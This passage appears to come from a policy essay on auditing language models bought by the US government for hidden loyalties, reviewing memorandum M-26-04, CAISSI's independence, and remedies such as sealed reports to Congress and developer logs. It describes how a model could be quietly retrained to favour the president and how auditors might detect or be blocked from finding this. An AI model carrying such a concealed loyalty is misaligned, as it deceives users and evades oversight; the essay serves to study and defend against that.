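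In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In principle this helps an auditor looking for hidden loyalties, since a memo assistant that protects a White House aide is plainly not neutral. But the executive decides what "neutral" means, and the president's own officials would judge whether a model's summary was fair, even when it covered something such as a court ruling against the president.

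Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, finds the memorandum weak in practice:

- Companies can evaluate their own models. An earlier budget office memorandum required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but this one doesn't mention it.
- Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had one.
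- Users who notice a biased answer usually report it to the company, which decides what to do about it.

Enforcement has also looked uneven. Kratsios told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok's organisation and others complained to the budget office about Grok's political output, including the "white genocide" claims, but as of March the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. Hickok has a stake in this, and the administration could have had ordinary reasons to keep Grok, such as its price of 42 cents per agency. Still, Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had led the administration's cost-cutting drive in 2025. This casts some doubt on whether executive testers will always want to catch a bias towards a company.

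Finally, the foundation argues that the access a government needs to check a model could also let it shape the model. If this means that testers could tamper with a model directly, it is the weakest part of the argument, because running tests on a copy doesn't change the developer's weights. According to press reports cited by Protect Democracy, the model also spends the 30-day review in a high-security environment that records who uses it.

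The more realistic danger comes after the tests. Suppose officials tell a developer that its model is unfair to the president, and the developer retrains it before release to avoid losing a contract. The officials haven't broken into anything, and they may sincerely believe they corrected a bias. But if the retrained model treats the president more leniently than other politicians, and the developer doesn't tell users, the model has a secret loyalty. An auditor could look for this by comparing the versions from before and after the government's comments, if somebody kept both.

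### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the present system can answer that elected officials are entitled to set policy for the tools their departments use. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The foundation largely agrees about policy, saying that any administration will and should review the models it uses.

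The reply works for open instructions but not for hidden ones. If a department tells its memo assistant to stress the costs of regulation, staff and auditors can read the instruction, and the next secretary can delete it. Staff couldn't see a loyalty in the weights, and it could outlast the official who wanted it. An auditor can partly distinguish loyalty to the official from obedience to department policy by testing the model on two sets of invented files. In the first set the secretary is in office, and in the second he has resigned and his successor takes the opposite view. A model loyal to the first secretary will keep protecting him in the second set, where a model that follows department policy should follow the successor.

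Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the testers prominence and money, ABC News reports. There is some support for this in Britain, where, according to Transformer, the UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more than three times CAISSI's staff and more influence across government. But the UK institute has kept publishing awkward results, including a report on its own mistakes. CAISSI has moved closer to the White House and published less, and so far its budget has not increased.

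Officials also have a sound reason to keep the test scenarios and the list of principals secret, because attackers could exploit them. But that reason doesn't justify hiding whether anyone tests for loyalties at all, how many tests they run, or who may block a report, since publishing those facts wouldn't help anyone to cheat.

Divisions within the executive branch may discourage officials from burying a finding, but they don't ensure that anyone looks for a hidden loyalty. Gizmodo describes officials fighting over who should test models, and much of what the public knows about CAISSI comes from leaks, so an official who ordered auditors to bury a finding would risk exposure. A tester who expects trouble, however, can avoid it by never writing the test, which leaves no finding to leak.

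### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness if the principal is in the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors with separate masters | Make it harder for one person to block every report | Executive auditors share a chief, however many there are |
| Protected posts | Make it harder to dismiss an auditor over a finding | The president may ignore the protection or defeat it in court |
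| Sealed results for Congress | Stop officials from rewriting or losing a report | Congress may do nothing with it |
| Outside audits | Bring in people the president doesn't employ | They need access that the government or developer can refuse |
| Developers' commitments | Make a request for a loyalty riskier | The developer may agree to the request |

Having auditors answer to different authorities matters more than having many auditors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each auditor has an even chance of finding a loyalty to the aide, and that the White House would allow a finding to be published one time in ten. At least one of three executive auditors working independently would find the loyalty 87.5% of the time, but the public would learn of it less than 9% of the time, because the same people would block all three. One auditor that reported to Congress and released 90% of its findings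 would expose the loyalty 45% of the time.

On this measure, a GAO unit would help more than another executive tester. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as outside assessors would add skill and a second opinion. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so if a model were loyal to someone in the executive branch, they would be little more independent than an executive tester.

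Congress could protect the head of CAISSI from dismissal, but courts might strike this protection down. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal by the president. A body that only tests models and reports has far less power, so judges might treat it differently. The removal of 17 inspectors general in 2025 suggests that legal protection without a quick remedy doesn't keep an auditor in the job. Putting CAISSI's duties into law would at least make the centre itself harder to abolish, as Transformer points out.

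A cheaper safeguard would be to seal the audit results against tampering. The auditor would send each report to the senior Republican and Democrat on a congressional committee on the day it was finished, before any official could edit it. The auditor could also publish a hash of the report, adding random text before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents by hashing likely versions. If officials later released an altered report, its hash wouldn't match the published one.

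The auditor's report must not pass through anyone who might gain by stopping it. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, and the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint urgent and credible. The law required the acting Director of National Intelligence to forward it to Congress within seven days. He held it back on the Justice Department's advice, and Congress received it only after Atkinson told the intelligence committees it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

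The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require leading developers to hire a licensed outside auditor, though they wouldn't have to follow its advice, according to Transformer. The bill would authorise $100 million for CAISSI, move it out of NIST and have it license the auditors. An administration that disliked a finding could therefore threaten the auditor's licence. Non-profits and universities that test commercial models without a licence would avoid this problem, but they couldn't see the versions built for government.

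Developers can also bind themselves. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

A promise to log every request from an official to change how a model treats a person, party or company, and to publish the number each year, would be easier to check. Technology companies already publish similar counts of government demands for users' data. The log would discourage officials from asking and give later investigators a place to start. It would fail if the official asked the chief executive in private and the chief executive agreed. The government's own testers would also be under the most pressure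 to find nothing in that case.
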